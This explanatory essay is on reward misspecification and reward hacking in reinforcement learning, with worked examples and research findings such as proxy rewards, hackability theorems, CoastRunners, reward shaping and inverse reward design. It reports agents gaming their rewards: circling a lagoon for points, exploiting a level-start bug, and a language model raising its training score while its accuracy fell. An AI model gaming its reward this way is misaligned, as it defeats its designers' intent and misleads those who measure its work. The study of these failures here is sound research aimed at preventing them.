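The delivery robot's behaviour also changes in jumps, but it does so when the exchange rate changes. In the ramp example, the proxy stays fixed while the learner improves. Stopping on the ramp may always have scored highest on the proxy and been something only the larger networks could learn.

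Sudden shifts in behaviour make it hard to predict from smaller models whether a larger one will misbehave. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a policy that people had already checked. They tested several detectors on five tasks. Each detector had, on at least one task, less than a 60% chance of rating a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random good one, compared with 50% for guessing.

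### More training, finer control and better information

Longer training, like a larger network, can make an agent more capable. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer on the proxy reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement. The proxy and true rewards both rose at first, but later the true reward fell while the proxy kept rising. This second misweighting therefore also did harm, though it had looked safe when only the size of the network varied.

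*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar split between reward and accuracy in a language model that learned to search for information and cite it. The reward added separate points for the right format, for searching and for citations that looked well supported. The training score reached about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Doubling the length limit didn't help, and the paper attributes the problem to the structure of the reward.

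Pan and colleagues also gave the traffic agent more precise control of acceleration. The proxy reward stayed about the same, but the true reward fell. In the COVID simulation, more testing gave the agent better information about infections. The proxy reward again stayed about the same, and the true reward fell slightly.

Greater ability didn't always hurt. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the ordinary game score. Agents with larger networks flew better and survived for longer, and so passed more checkpoints, which earn points. The proxy was wrong but led to much the same behaviour. (A few agents instead found a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting at all.)

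Whether anything went wrong in the glucose case is debatable. The proxy measured the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment for someone with little money. The researchers priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit is worth about 4,200 extra units. Larger networks lowered the risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall. Many patients would accept that trade. Another team later used the same simulator with health as the true reward and a proxy that prioritizes saving money on insulin.

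### Why a good correlation isn't enough

To check whether these proxies were simply bad ones, Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 episodes, for agents very early in training and again at their highest proxy reward. The correlation was usually positive and often strong, even where true reward fell. It was lower after training but still high. Only the proxy that replaced commute time with average speed had a negative correlation. It was among the worst for reward hacking, while the proxies with very high correlations did no harm.

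A correlation between a proxy and the true goal describes only the episodes used to calculate it. On ordinary roads, faster traffic means shorter commutes because drivers rarely park on on-ramps. Training reinforces any behaviour that raises the proxy, including behaviour too rare to have affected the correlation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats a learned reward as a weighted mix of what people really find acceptable and an irrelevant feature they happened to reward. In its small example, training on this mix lowers true acceptance even though the reward had looked predictive.

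Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turned this into a definition. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under some ordinary "base" policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking happens when training on that proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy. They tested this definition in five environments, three of them from Pan and colleagues' work. In all five, the proxy and true reward were positively correlated under the base policy, and training on the proxy alone then made the true reward worse. These are the median true rewards over five runs in the three shared environments:

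| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

The traffic score is the negative of the total commute time, so training on average speed raised the total to about 25 times what it was with ordinary driving.

They also proved a bound that depends on how unusual the new behaviour is. If the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of c under the base policy, then

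gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − c²) × D)) / c

Both gains are relative to the base policy and measured in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. D (the chi-squared divergence) is large when the new policy often does things that the base policy rarely did. With a correlation of 0.9 and a proxy gain of 1.5, the true reward must rise by at least 0.70 if D is 4. If D is 25, the true reward is no longer guaranteed to rise and could fall by as much as 0.76.

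This suggests subtracting a penalty for unusual behaviour from the proxy during training. With the best version of the penalty in each case, the true rewards were −1,150 for traffic, −10.24 for the pandemic and −47,600 for glucose, all better than the base policy. However, the researchers used the true reward to tune the penalty's strength, which a designer without access to it couldn't do.

Other recent work tries to repair the proxy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, attribute many failures to designers who misjudge how small rewards add up over an episode. For example, an agent may circle a racetrack collecting checkpoint points instead of finishing. Their method trains an agent on the proxy, has a person compare its behaviour with that of a safer policy, and learns a correction to add to the reward.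 The correction mainly lowers the reward for steps that the proxy overrated and leaves the rest unchanged. On Pan and colleagues' benchmark, the method did at least as well as the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, and correcting a few kinds of step could be enough. A simulated person made the comparisons, using the true reward with some random errors. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reports good results from giving less weight to uncertain rewards, also with simulated feedback.

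### Any error leaves some room for hacking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two rewards hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. A tie under one of the rewards doesn't count as opposite. By this definition, a proxy rules out reward hacking completely only if it never reverses the true reward's ranking of any two policies.

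"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, but the proxy reward gives 1 point for each. Despite the wrong weights, the robot can't raise the proxy reward by switching to a set of rooms with a lower true reward, because any two rooms are truly worth more than any one. If the kitchen is truly worth 3 points, the proxy becomes hackable, because switching from the kitchen alone to the attic and bedroom raises the proxy reward from 1 to 2 but lowers the true reward from 3 to 2.5.

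This robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but most learners can also act at random, at least during training, and that changes the answer. Skalse and colleagues proved that over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or if one of them is trivial, meaning it rates all policies as equal. The result holds for any environment with finitely many situations and actions.

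For example, suppose the true rate for the delivery robot is 50 Wh per minute, but the designer uses 30. The three routes rank in the same order under both rates. Now suppose the robot tosses a coin each morning to choose between the slow route and the steady one.

| Policy | True cost (rate 50) | Proxy cost (rate 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1,250 Wh | 950 Wh |
| Fast | 1,400 Wh | 1,200 Wh |
| Coin toss between slow and steady | 1,550 Wh | 1,100 Wh |
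| Slow | 1,850 Wh | 1,250 Wh |

A robot that switches from the fast route to the coin toss raises its proxy score but lowers its true score. At the true rate, the fast route is exactly as good as a mixture that takes the steady route 75% of the time. At the proxy rate, it is as good as a mixture that takes the steady route about 17% of the time. The two rewards rank the fast route and any mixture between these percentages in opposite orders. These conflicts disappear only when the two percentages are equal, which here requires a proxy rate of exactly 50.

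Skalse and colleagues show that the same result holds even for policies within any fixed distance of the best one, and for policies that are only slightly random. It doesn't hold for a finite list of policies. If the delivery robot can't randomise, for example, any rate from 27.5 to 80 is safe.

### How the theorem fits with the bound

The two results seem at first to conflict. Under the theorem, any error in the robot's rate makes hacking possible, but in the earlier table an error of 39 caused no loss.

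The table gives the loss after training has found the best policy for the proxy. At a rate of 30, that policy is still the steady route, so the final loss is zero. The theorem covers every pair of policies, including ones that the robot might pass through or get stuck on during training, and a reversal of any size counts.

The limit on the loss applies to these pairs too, because its derivation assumes only that B scores at least as well as A on the proxy. At a rate of 30, the largest possible loss from switching is 350 Wh, which is the error of 20 multiplied by a difference of 17.5 minutes. At a rate of 49, hacking is still possible, but the largest loss is only about 9 Wh.

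Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, "arguably too strict", and that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition counts a policy with a low proxy score and a high true score as evidence of a problem, even if training would never find that policy. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its dishwashing reward would be low if it did. Laidlaw and colleagues also consider the definition too restrictive, since real proxies almost never match the true reward as closely as it requires.

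Skalse and colleagues suggest, as one alternative, counting a reversal only if it lowers the true reward by more than a chosen amount. The bound converts that amount into a tolerance for error in the weights. If the delivery robot's designer can accept a loss of 50 Wh, and no two policies differ by more than 20 minutes, then any rate within 2.5 Wh per minute of the true one is close enough.

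## Why can a learner do well on its score and still miss what was wanted?

Tolerance for error in the weights helps only if the reward measures everything the designer cares about. Suppose the delivery robot's steady route crosses a school playground, while a back street takes the same 15 minutes and uses 510 Wh instead of 500. The designer would gladly use an extra 10 Wh to keep the robot away from the children. But the reward counts only time and energy, so the playground route scores better by 10 Wh at every value of r, and the robot would take it even if the designer knew the exact value of a minute.

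### Goods that the reward leaves out

Leaving something out of a weighted sum is the same as giving it a weight of zero. The limit on the loss still applies, with the whole of the true weight as the error. If crossing the playground does harm worth 1,000 Wh, one trip can lose at most 1,000 Wh. (It actually loses 990, because the robot saves 10 Wh of energy.)

An agent with more options can do more damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied an agent that keeps changing the world to raise its reward. Their model has four main assumptions:

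- The designer cares about several goods, and more of any of them is better.
- The goods compete for limited resources, and every increase in a good uses some of them up.
- The reward rises with some of the goods and ignores the rest.
- The agent works step by step and eventually gets the reward as high as it can go.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designer values ad revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and the true total is their sum. Users' attention and the space on the page are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designer rewards only revenue and engagement. Suppose the site starts with the amounts in the first row below, and none of the four amounts can fall below zero.

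| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The true total rises at first because the site has diversity and well-being to spare. Cutting diversity from 7 to 6 frees enough resources to raise revenue from 1 to about 3.7. Near the end, cutting diversity from 1 to 0 raises revenue only from 7 to about 7.07. The agent still makes the cut, because diversity has no weight in its reward.

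Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent's changes to the world settle down, every good omitted from the reward ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted good were above that level, the agent could reduce it a little further, use the freed resources to increase a good in the reward, and score higher. They also prove that the true total eventually drops below any chosen level, whichever goods the reward includes, provided that every large enough change to the world is either impossible or bad and that some omitted good can fall far enough.

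### How far the theorem reaches

The condition about large changes rules out some simple cases. Suppose each extra unit of revenue always removes one unit of well-being. However much the agent trades well-being for revenue, the true total stays the same if the designer values the two equally, and keeps rising if the designer values revenue twice as much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns are enough to meet the condition, given some technical assumptions. Diminishing returns here means that the more of a good there is, the less a further unit of resources put into it adds to the true total, with the gain shrinking towards zero.

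The theorem also requires goods that can fall a long way. On the website, no good can fall below zero, so the final total is about 14.1 whatever amounts the site starts with. If the site began with 9.85 units of diversity and 1 unit of each other good, its total would be 12.85, and the agent would raise it to about 14.1.

Goods don't always compete. In the Riverraid experiment, agents rewarded for surviving also passed more checkpoints, which counted toward the true score. In the model, one good can increase without reducing another only while some resources are unused.

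Incomplete rewards are therefore not always disastrous, but early success is weak evidence about what further training will do. The website's designer would see the true total rise from 16 to 20 before it started to fall.

### Holding goods fixed and changing the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse several remedies, one of which is to make the agent keep every omitted good at its starting level. Any gain in reward is then a real gain, if the reward values the remaining goods correctly. On the website, though, keeping diversity and well-being at 7 would use up nearly all the resources, so the agent could not improve anything. The rule also requires the agent to protect many goods that nobody has listed.

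Another remedy is to change the reward as the agent works. At first, revenue and engagement add most to the true total per unit of resources, so rewarding them is right. Once all four goods reach 5, they add equally, and the designer should switch the agent off. This works only if the agent moves slowly compared with how often the designer checks on it, and if it never destroys an omitted good when it gains nothing by doing so. If the agent might do this, the only safe choice in the model is to switch it off immediately.

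Combining the two remedies works best. In each round, the designer rewards the good that adds most per unit of resources together with the one that adds least, and the agent holds the others fixed. Pairing revenue with diversity moves them from 1 and 7 to 5 and 5. Pairing engagement with well-being does the same, and after two rounds the total is 20, the highest possible. However, the designer has to know at every stage how much each good matters, including well-being, which the designer had left out because it was hard to measure.

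### The boat that never finished the race

Sometimes the reward has only one term, which the designer assumes will stand in for the whole goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players score points by hitting targets along the course but get no direct reward for progress around it. The researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race.

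Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. Its average score was still 20% higher than human players', and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

The reward had only one term, so there were no ratios to correct. Doubling the points for every target would have doubled the score for circling as well as for racing. The designer could have added a bonus for finishing. If the human players finished their races, a bonus of more than 20% of their average score would have made an ordinary race score higher than the loop. But the designer would have had to know about the loop to choose that number, and the bonus would have had to be larger if the lagoon had more targets.

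OpenAI suggested imitating human players, asking people to evaluate some of the agent's attempts, or training the agent on many similar games so that it learns that the point of a race is to finish it. OpenAI also warned that the last approach could mislead the agent. If many racing games give only a small penalty for leaving the road, an agent trained on them might wrongly treat leaving the road as minor in a setting where much more is at stake.

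*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as compression. A designer reduces many aims to one score, so very different behaviours can get the same score. For example, a program that checks only the final answer to a maths problem gives the same reward to a sound proof and a made-up one if both reach the same answer.

DeepMind (2020) interprets the boat's targets as reward shaping instead. Shaping guides learning by adding reward for things the designer doesn't want for their own sake. On this reading, the targets were supposed to lead the boat around the course, but the agent learned to collect the reward from them instead. An experiment with a simulated bicycle had shown the same problem eighteen years earlier.

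### Guidance mistaken for a goal

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. Because a beginner would almost never reach the goal by chance, they rewarded the agent for getting closer. At first they didn't penalise it for moving away. According to a passage quoted by Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, say that it circled the goal, which the same reward would also encourage.)

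Suppose an agent riding a bicycle earns 1 point for each metre it moves closer to a goal 1,000 metres away, and loses nothing for moving further away. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points. Riding in a circle with a radius of 30 metres around the start takes the bicycle 60 metres closer to the goal and then 60 metres further away, so each lap earns 60 points. After 17 laps, the agent has 1,020 points, more than it would earn by riding straight to the goal, and it can keep circling.

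Subtracting a point for each metre lost would make every lap worth zero. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives every situation a number, its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. For a step from situation s to situation s′, the extra reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is the potential and γ is the discount factor. Over three steps, starting in s₀ and ending in s₃, the discounted extra rewards are

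[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The terms for s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀), and after T steps the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). In a task that never ends, the first part shrinks towards zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within limits. In a task with an end, the designer can set the final potential to zero. Either way,

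new return = old return − Φ(s₀)

Every policy that starts in s₀ loses the same amount. The ranking of policies doesn't change, and the best one stays the best.

For a loop with discounting, take three places with potentials 0, 10 and 20, and let γ be 0.9. Going from the first to the second earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Going on to the third earns 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8, and returning to the first earns 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −20. The discounted total is

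9 + 0.9 × 8 + 0.81 × (−20) = 0

The γ in the formula is necessary. With the plain differences of 10, 10 and −20, the discounted total would be 10 + 9 − 16.2 = 2.8, so the agent would gain reward by going round. The final potential must also be zero, or at least the same for all endings. Otherwise, the leftover term rewards the agent for being in one place rather than another when time runs out.

Ng and colleagues also show that if the designer knows nothing more about the task, any extra reward that doesn't follow the rule may change the best policy. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant still leaves the best policy unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result by describing every change to a reward that preserves the best policies.

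The proof is about the best policy, so it doesn't guarantee faster learning. A poorly chosen potential can steer an untrained agent in the wrong direction for a long time, and if training stops early, the agent may not have recovered.

### When even a small reward for a means is too much

Marklund and colleagues give an example in which a small reward for a useful step produces the worst policy available. A clinic can illustrate the example's three situations. The clinic earns nothing while it waits for a patient. It then puts the patient through an unpleasant exercise, for a reward of −1, and finally cures them, for +100. The patient leaves, and the next one arrives after 100 steps on average.

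If the clinic cures each patient after one exercise, a full cycle takes 102 steps and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 a step. If the designer then changes the reward for the exercise from −1 to +1, because exercises lead to cures, the same cycle earns 101 points, or about 0.99 a step. Repeating the exercise with the same patient forever earns 1 a step, so the best policy for this reward never cures anyone. Its true score, under the original reward, is −1 a step, the lowest possible.

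The example depends on a goal that is very valuable but that the agent can't reach often, and a useful step that it can repeat any number of times. Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem only for this three-situation example, and they expect their definition of the error to be too strict for most real tasks. But they point to similar behaviour in games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to climb a ladder to get a key, an agent with a reward learned from people's judgements stayed at the top of the ladder.

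A reward learned from people's preferences can include a bonus that nobody deliberately put there. People who compare two short clips of a game tend to prefer the one that ends closer to success, even if neither clip shows any success. The usual learning method assumes that they judge only what happens inside the clip, so it assigns reward to being close. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps by their long-term prospects, this method learns the prospects themselves as the reward, apart from a constant. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a fix, which is to score each clip by the rewards inside it plus the prospects at its end, and to learn the two separately.

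A state's long-term prospects work well as a potential, because the agent then gains points for approaching the goal and loses them for retreating. Using those prospects directly as the reward causes trouble, because the agent can collect the same points again at every step by staying where it is.

### Rewards for limited learners

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recount that Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto found that the best reward for training a limited learner can differ from the true reward, which is the designer's own measure of success. According to Marklund and colleagues, this research also found that the best rewards often include useful steps as well as final goals, because this speeds up learning. Biologists explain the appetite for food and play in a similar way. Both seem to be built in, although they contribute to reproduction only indirectly.

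Suppose an agent can look only one step ahead. Turning left earns 1 point immediately, while turning right earns nothing at first but 10 points a step later. With the true reward, the agent turns left. If the designer adds 2 points for turning right, the agent turns right and collects the 10 points.

The added points can become a problem when a better learner uses the same reward. If it can circle back to the junction, it may keep turning right for 2 points each time and never collect the 10. A potential of 10 on the place to the right would help the short-sighted agent without creating this loop.

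The earlier Hungry Thirsty experiment also shows that the best reward depends on the learner. The true score itself was the best reward for only two of the four algorithms. The rewards that beat it with the other two may only have helped the agents learn faster, but they would still be the right choice for a designer who had no time to train for longer.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

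Singh, Lewis and Barto consider a learner with limits, whereas inverse reward design, which treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, deals with the designer's limits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers usually write rewards that work well in the training environment.

Let v be the weights the designer wrote and w a candidate for the true weights. M is the expected total of each measure when a robot trained on v acts in the training environment. The probability of w, given v, is then proportional to

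prior(w) × e^(β × Σ w × M) / Z(w)

The prior is how likely w seemed beforehand. The sum is the score that w gives to the behaviour that v produces in training. β is higher for a more reliable designer. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written, so that a candidate doesn't look likely just because it gives high scores to everything.

Suppose the delivery robot's designer wrote a rate of 20 Wh per minute, which produces the steady route, but could have written 5 for the slow route or 100 for the fast one. Suppose also that the true rate is either 5 or 50, each equally likely beforehand, and that β is 0.01 per Wh. If the true rate is 5, the slow, steady and fast routes have costs of 500, 575 and 950 Wh, and the formula gives a 32% chance that the designer would write 20. If the true rate is 50, that chance is 82%. The robot should therefore assign a probability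 of about 72% to a true rate of 50.

The new road takes 12 minutes and uses 590 Wh. When it opens, it is 60 Wh better than the steady route if each minute counts as 50 Wh, and 75 Wh worse if each minute counts as 5 Wh. It is about 22 Wh better on average, but a robot that guards against the worst case stays on the steady route.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps included 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten about. The robot never touches lava in training, so the weight on lava has no effect on its reward there. The written reward therefore provides no evidence about the right weight for lava, which could be a large penalty.

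The robot draws a sample of likely weights and chooses the path whose worst score across those weights is highest. In the simplest version, it had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain and reliably avoided the lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove through the lava. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings for every terrain in training, but on lava one gave the reading for grass and the other gave the reading for the target. The cautious robot chose a target where the two readings matched.

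A harder version had no indicator for lava, only 50 numbers describing how each square looked. The cautious robot still avoided lava when the reward came directly from those numbers. Both the cautious and the literal robot did worse when a program first classified every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the program classified some lava squares as targets. The cautious robot had to find a weighted sum of the 50 numbers that would explain behaviour planned on the classified map, and estimate how uncertain that sum was.

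The method has several limits:

- A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should ask the designer instead.
- Evaluating candidate rewards means working out how a robot would behave under them, which takes too much computation in complex environments.
- The true reward has to be close to one of the candidates. The experiments considered only weighted sums.
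- The model of the designer's mistakes is simple and doesn't include systematic errors, such as always forgetting the same kind of hazard.

Worst-case planning also depends on where the designer places zero. If all of an option's measures are zero, its score is zero under every set of weights, so the robot will choose it over anything that could score below zero. When the researchers compared several reference points, they got the best results by measuring everything relative to the robot's average behaviour in training.

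Singha's 2026 method is similar but doesn't try to work out what the designer meant. It reduces a reward when several estimates of the expected return disagree, or when the people rating an action disagree. In simulations, it cut reward hacking by up to 93.6%. It assumes that disagreement tends to show where rewards are wrong, which may not be true. For example, an agent that had circled the lagoon thousands of times in CoastRunners would have very consistent estimates of the loop's value.

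### Finding the fault

To find out what went wrong, the designer can score both the learner's behaviour and the intended behaviour on the written reward.

If the wanted behaviour scores higher than what the learner did, the reward ranks the two correctly and the fault is in the learning. The learner may not have found the better policy, like the agent that kept going into the pit for 5 points. Or it may have learned a goal that differs from the reward, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Suppose every customer in training had a blue door, and the robot skilfully delivers a parcel to a blue door when the customer's door is red. The reward would be higher for the red door, so the robot needs training with doors of other colours, not a change to the weights. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the synonyms and close relatives of reward hacking, but a designer has to distinguish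 the two to know what to change.

If the learner's behaviour scores higher than the wanted behaviour, the problem is in the reward. The designer can first remove any shaping rewards and score both behaviours again. If the wanted behaviour now scores higher, the shaping rewards caused the problem, and deriving them from a potential function may fix it.

Otherwise, the designer can compare the two behaviours on each measure. If the wanted behaviour is better on at least one, giving that measure enough weight would make that behaviour score higher, so the weights may be wrong. The designer still has to check that the new weights work for other choices. If the wanted behaviour isn't better on any measure, changing the weights can't help. The back street is no faster than the playground route and uses more energy, so the designer has to add a term for the children's safety. In CoastRunners, finishing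 the race scores fewer points than the loop, and points are the only measure, so the designer has to reward something else.

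## Which preferences can no set of weights express?

Sometimes no set of weights selects an option, even though it does well on the measures in the reward. Suppose a new towpath gives the delivery robot a fourth route, which takes 20 minutes and uses 470 Wh. The slow route uses less energy but takes 10 minutes longer. The steady route is 5 minutes quicker but uses 30 Wh more, and the fast route uses far more energy than either. No other single route beats the towpath on both measures, so it belongs to the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option beats on one measure without doing worse on another.

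Yet the towpath never has the lowest total, whatever a minute is worth. Its total is lower than the steady route's only if a minute is worth less than 6 Wh, and lower than the slow route's only if a minute is worth more than 12 Wh. It comes closest at 10 Wh per minute, where it totals 670 Wh and the slow and steady routes each total 650 Wh.

A graph with time on one axis and energy on the other shows why. At 20 minutes, the straight line between the slow route and the steady route is at 450 Wh, and the towpath is 20 Wh above it. Choosing the lowest weighted sum is like sliding a ruler towards the routes from the corner where time and energy are lowest, and taking the first route it touches. The weights set the ruler's angle. Because the towpath lies above the line, the ruler touches another route first at every angle. *Scalar reward is not enough* uses this limitation as one of its arguments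 against relying on a single reward.

However, the robot can reach the line by mixing routes. If it takes the slow route one day in three and the steady route on the other two, it averages 20 minutes and 450 Wh, which beats the towpath. For a designer who cares only about averages, it is no loss that the weights never select the towpath. (They don't reliably select the mixture either. At 10 Wh per minute the slow route, the steady route and every mixture of them tie, and at any other rate a single route is better than the mixture.)

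A customer who needs every delivery within 20 minutes would disagree, because the mixture is late one day in three. The steady route is always on time but uses 30 Wh more than the towpath. For this customer, the towpath is the best of the four.

### Scoring the average or averaging the scores

The designer and the customer both average and score the delivery times, but in opposite orders. Suppose a delivery time scores 1 if it is 20 minutes or less and 0 otherwise. Averaging the mixture's times first gives 20 minutes, which scores 1. Scoring each delivery first gives 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.67. With a nonlinear score like this one, the order can change which policy is best. It makes no difference with a weighted sum, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages.

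Which order is right depends on the goal. Suppose the robot can make one delivery a day, to either Ann or Ben, and the designer wants the worse-off customer to do as well as possible. If the robot tosses a coin each morning, each customer averages half a parcel a day, so the score of the averages is 0.5. But one of them gets nothing each day, so the average of the daily scores is 0. The score of the averages makes sense if the parcels contain books, but the average of the daily scores is the right measure if they contain medicine that both people need daily.

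When each delivery has its own score, the designer may be able to keep a weighted sum by changing the measures. Suppose the reward ignores minutes and instead subtracts a fixed penalty for any delivery that takes over 20 minutes. If the penalty is more than 120 Wh, the slow route's energy use plus the penalty exceeds the towpath's 470 Wh, and the towpath becomes the best route. So whether any set of weights can express a preference depends on which measures are being weighted. With this penalty, the robot also needs to keep track of how long it has been travelling.

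### Why non-linear scores are hard to learn step by step

Most learning algorithms rely on the return being the next reward plus the discounted return after that. This lets a learner work out the best way to continue from a situation without knowing the rewards it has already received. If the total is scored with a non-linear function, the best way to continue can depend on those earlier rewards.

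Suppose a robot collects cans and bottles, and its score is the smaller of the two totals. With three cans and one bottle, only another bottle raises the score, while with one can and three bottles, only another can does. The robot could be in the same place in both cases, so a rule based only on its location can't always choose the right item.

Bowling and colleagues give an example involving risk. An agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the two first rewards are equally likely, and the designer scores a policy by its average total reward minus k times the variance of that total. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. When k is above 2, choosing the opposite scores higher, but the agent can do this only if it remembers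 its first reward.

Bowling and colleagues fix this example by adding the first reward to what the agent observes. The agent can then learn the right policy, but an ordinary reward still can't match every ranking based on variance. With k = 3, a sure 1 ranks above an even chance of 1 or 2. If we mix each option equally with a sure 5, the scores become −9 and about −6.3, so the ranking reverses, which can't happen when options are ranked by the average of a single utility.

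### Ten treasures and eleven sets of weights

In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) tested how much of a Pareto front different methods of multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) find. In their first task, a submarine looks for treasure and loses a point for every step. Treasure is more valuable the further away it is. The front has ten solutions and a dent between the nearest treasure and the farthest. They trained agents with 11 sets of weights, from one extreme to the other in steps of 0.1, and repeated the experiment ten times.

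The weighted sum found two of the ten solutions, the nearest treasure and the farthest. Chebyshev scalarisation found three. This method takes the best value on each measure as a reference point and scores each option by its largest weighted shortfall from that point. For the delivery robot, the reference point is 10 minutes and 350 Wh. With weights of 12 per minute and 1 per watt-hour, the largest shortfall is 120 for the towpath, 150 for the steady route, 240 for the slow one and 550 for the fast one. The method chooses the towpath, which has the lowest score.

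Chebyshev scalarisation can therefore find solutions in a dent in principle, but it rarely did in this experiment. One likely reason is that the algorithm applied the formula at each step to its estimates of future totals and ignored what the agent had already collected or spent. Shah and Jeewa also observed that both methods found some solutions during training and then lost them.

A third method, Pareto Q-learning, found nine of the ten. It keeps a set of possible trade-offs for each action instead of reducing them to one score, so it doesn't need weights during training.

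How much the missing solutions matter again depends on whether only average results matter. After discounting, the nearest treasure is worth 1 with a time penalty of 1, and the farthest is worth 18.61 with a time penalty of 8.64. The extra solution that Chebyshev scalarisation typically found was worth 1.96 with a time penalty of about 4.1. A submarine that switched between the nearest and farthest treasures could get an average value of about 8.1 for the same average time penalty.

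The weighted sum did better in the second task, which had three goals and an unknown Pareto front. With 64 sets of weights, it found 14 solutions, while Chebyshev scalarisation found 11, according to the paper's text (its table gives 12 and 9). Pareto Q-learning couldn't handle this task because there were too many states to store.

### What the axioms demand of a trade-off

The towpath example shows that weights on two particular measures can fail to express a preference. Bowling and colleagues proved a general result: a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, fits a ranking if and only if the ranking meets the five conditions from the first section. The ranking determines the discount for each step and everything about the reward except its unit. A designer with a definite ranking of all histories therefore can't pick a discount factor for convenience or add a constant to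 every reward.

Transitivity means that exchange rates have to agree with one another. If a rescue is worth three cans and a can is worth 20 Wh, then a rescue must be worth 60 Wh. Some natural ways of comparing options break this rule. Suppose a designer prefers whichever of two routes is better on more measures:

| Route | Speed | Energy use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | middle | worst |
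| B | middle | worst | best |
| C | worst | best | middle |

Route A beats B on speed and energy use, B beats C on speed and safety, and C beats A on energy use and safety. Someone who prefers whichever route is better on two of the three criteria will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of weights can express these preferences, because a weighted sum gives each route a single score, and if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A must also score higher than C.

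Preferences that include a limit on an average can violate independence. Suppose the delivery robot should use as little energy as possible while averaging 20 minutes or less. The steady route is then better than the slow one, which takes 30 minutes and so exceeds the limit. If each is mixed equally with the fast route, the slow mixture averages 20 minutes and 625 Wh, and the steady mixture averages 12.5 minutes and 700 Wh. Both meet the limit, so the slow mixture is now better because it uses less energy. Mixing the same third route into both options has reversed the preference, which independence does not allow. Bowling and colleagues use an example of this form to make the same point.

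People's choices can also violate independence. In the Allais paradox, which the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options. Bowling and colleagues reply to such evidence that their theorem is about the goals people would express, which are distinct from how they behave.

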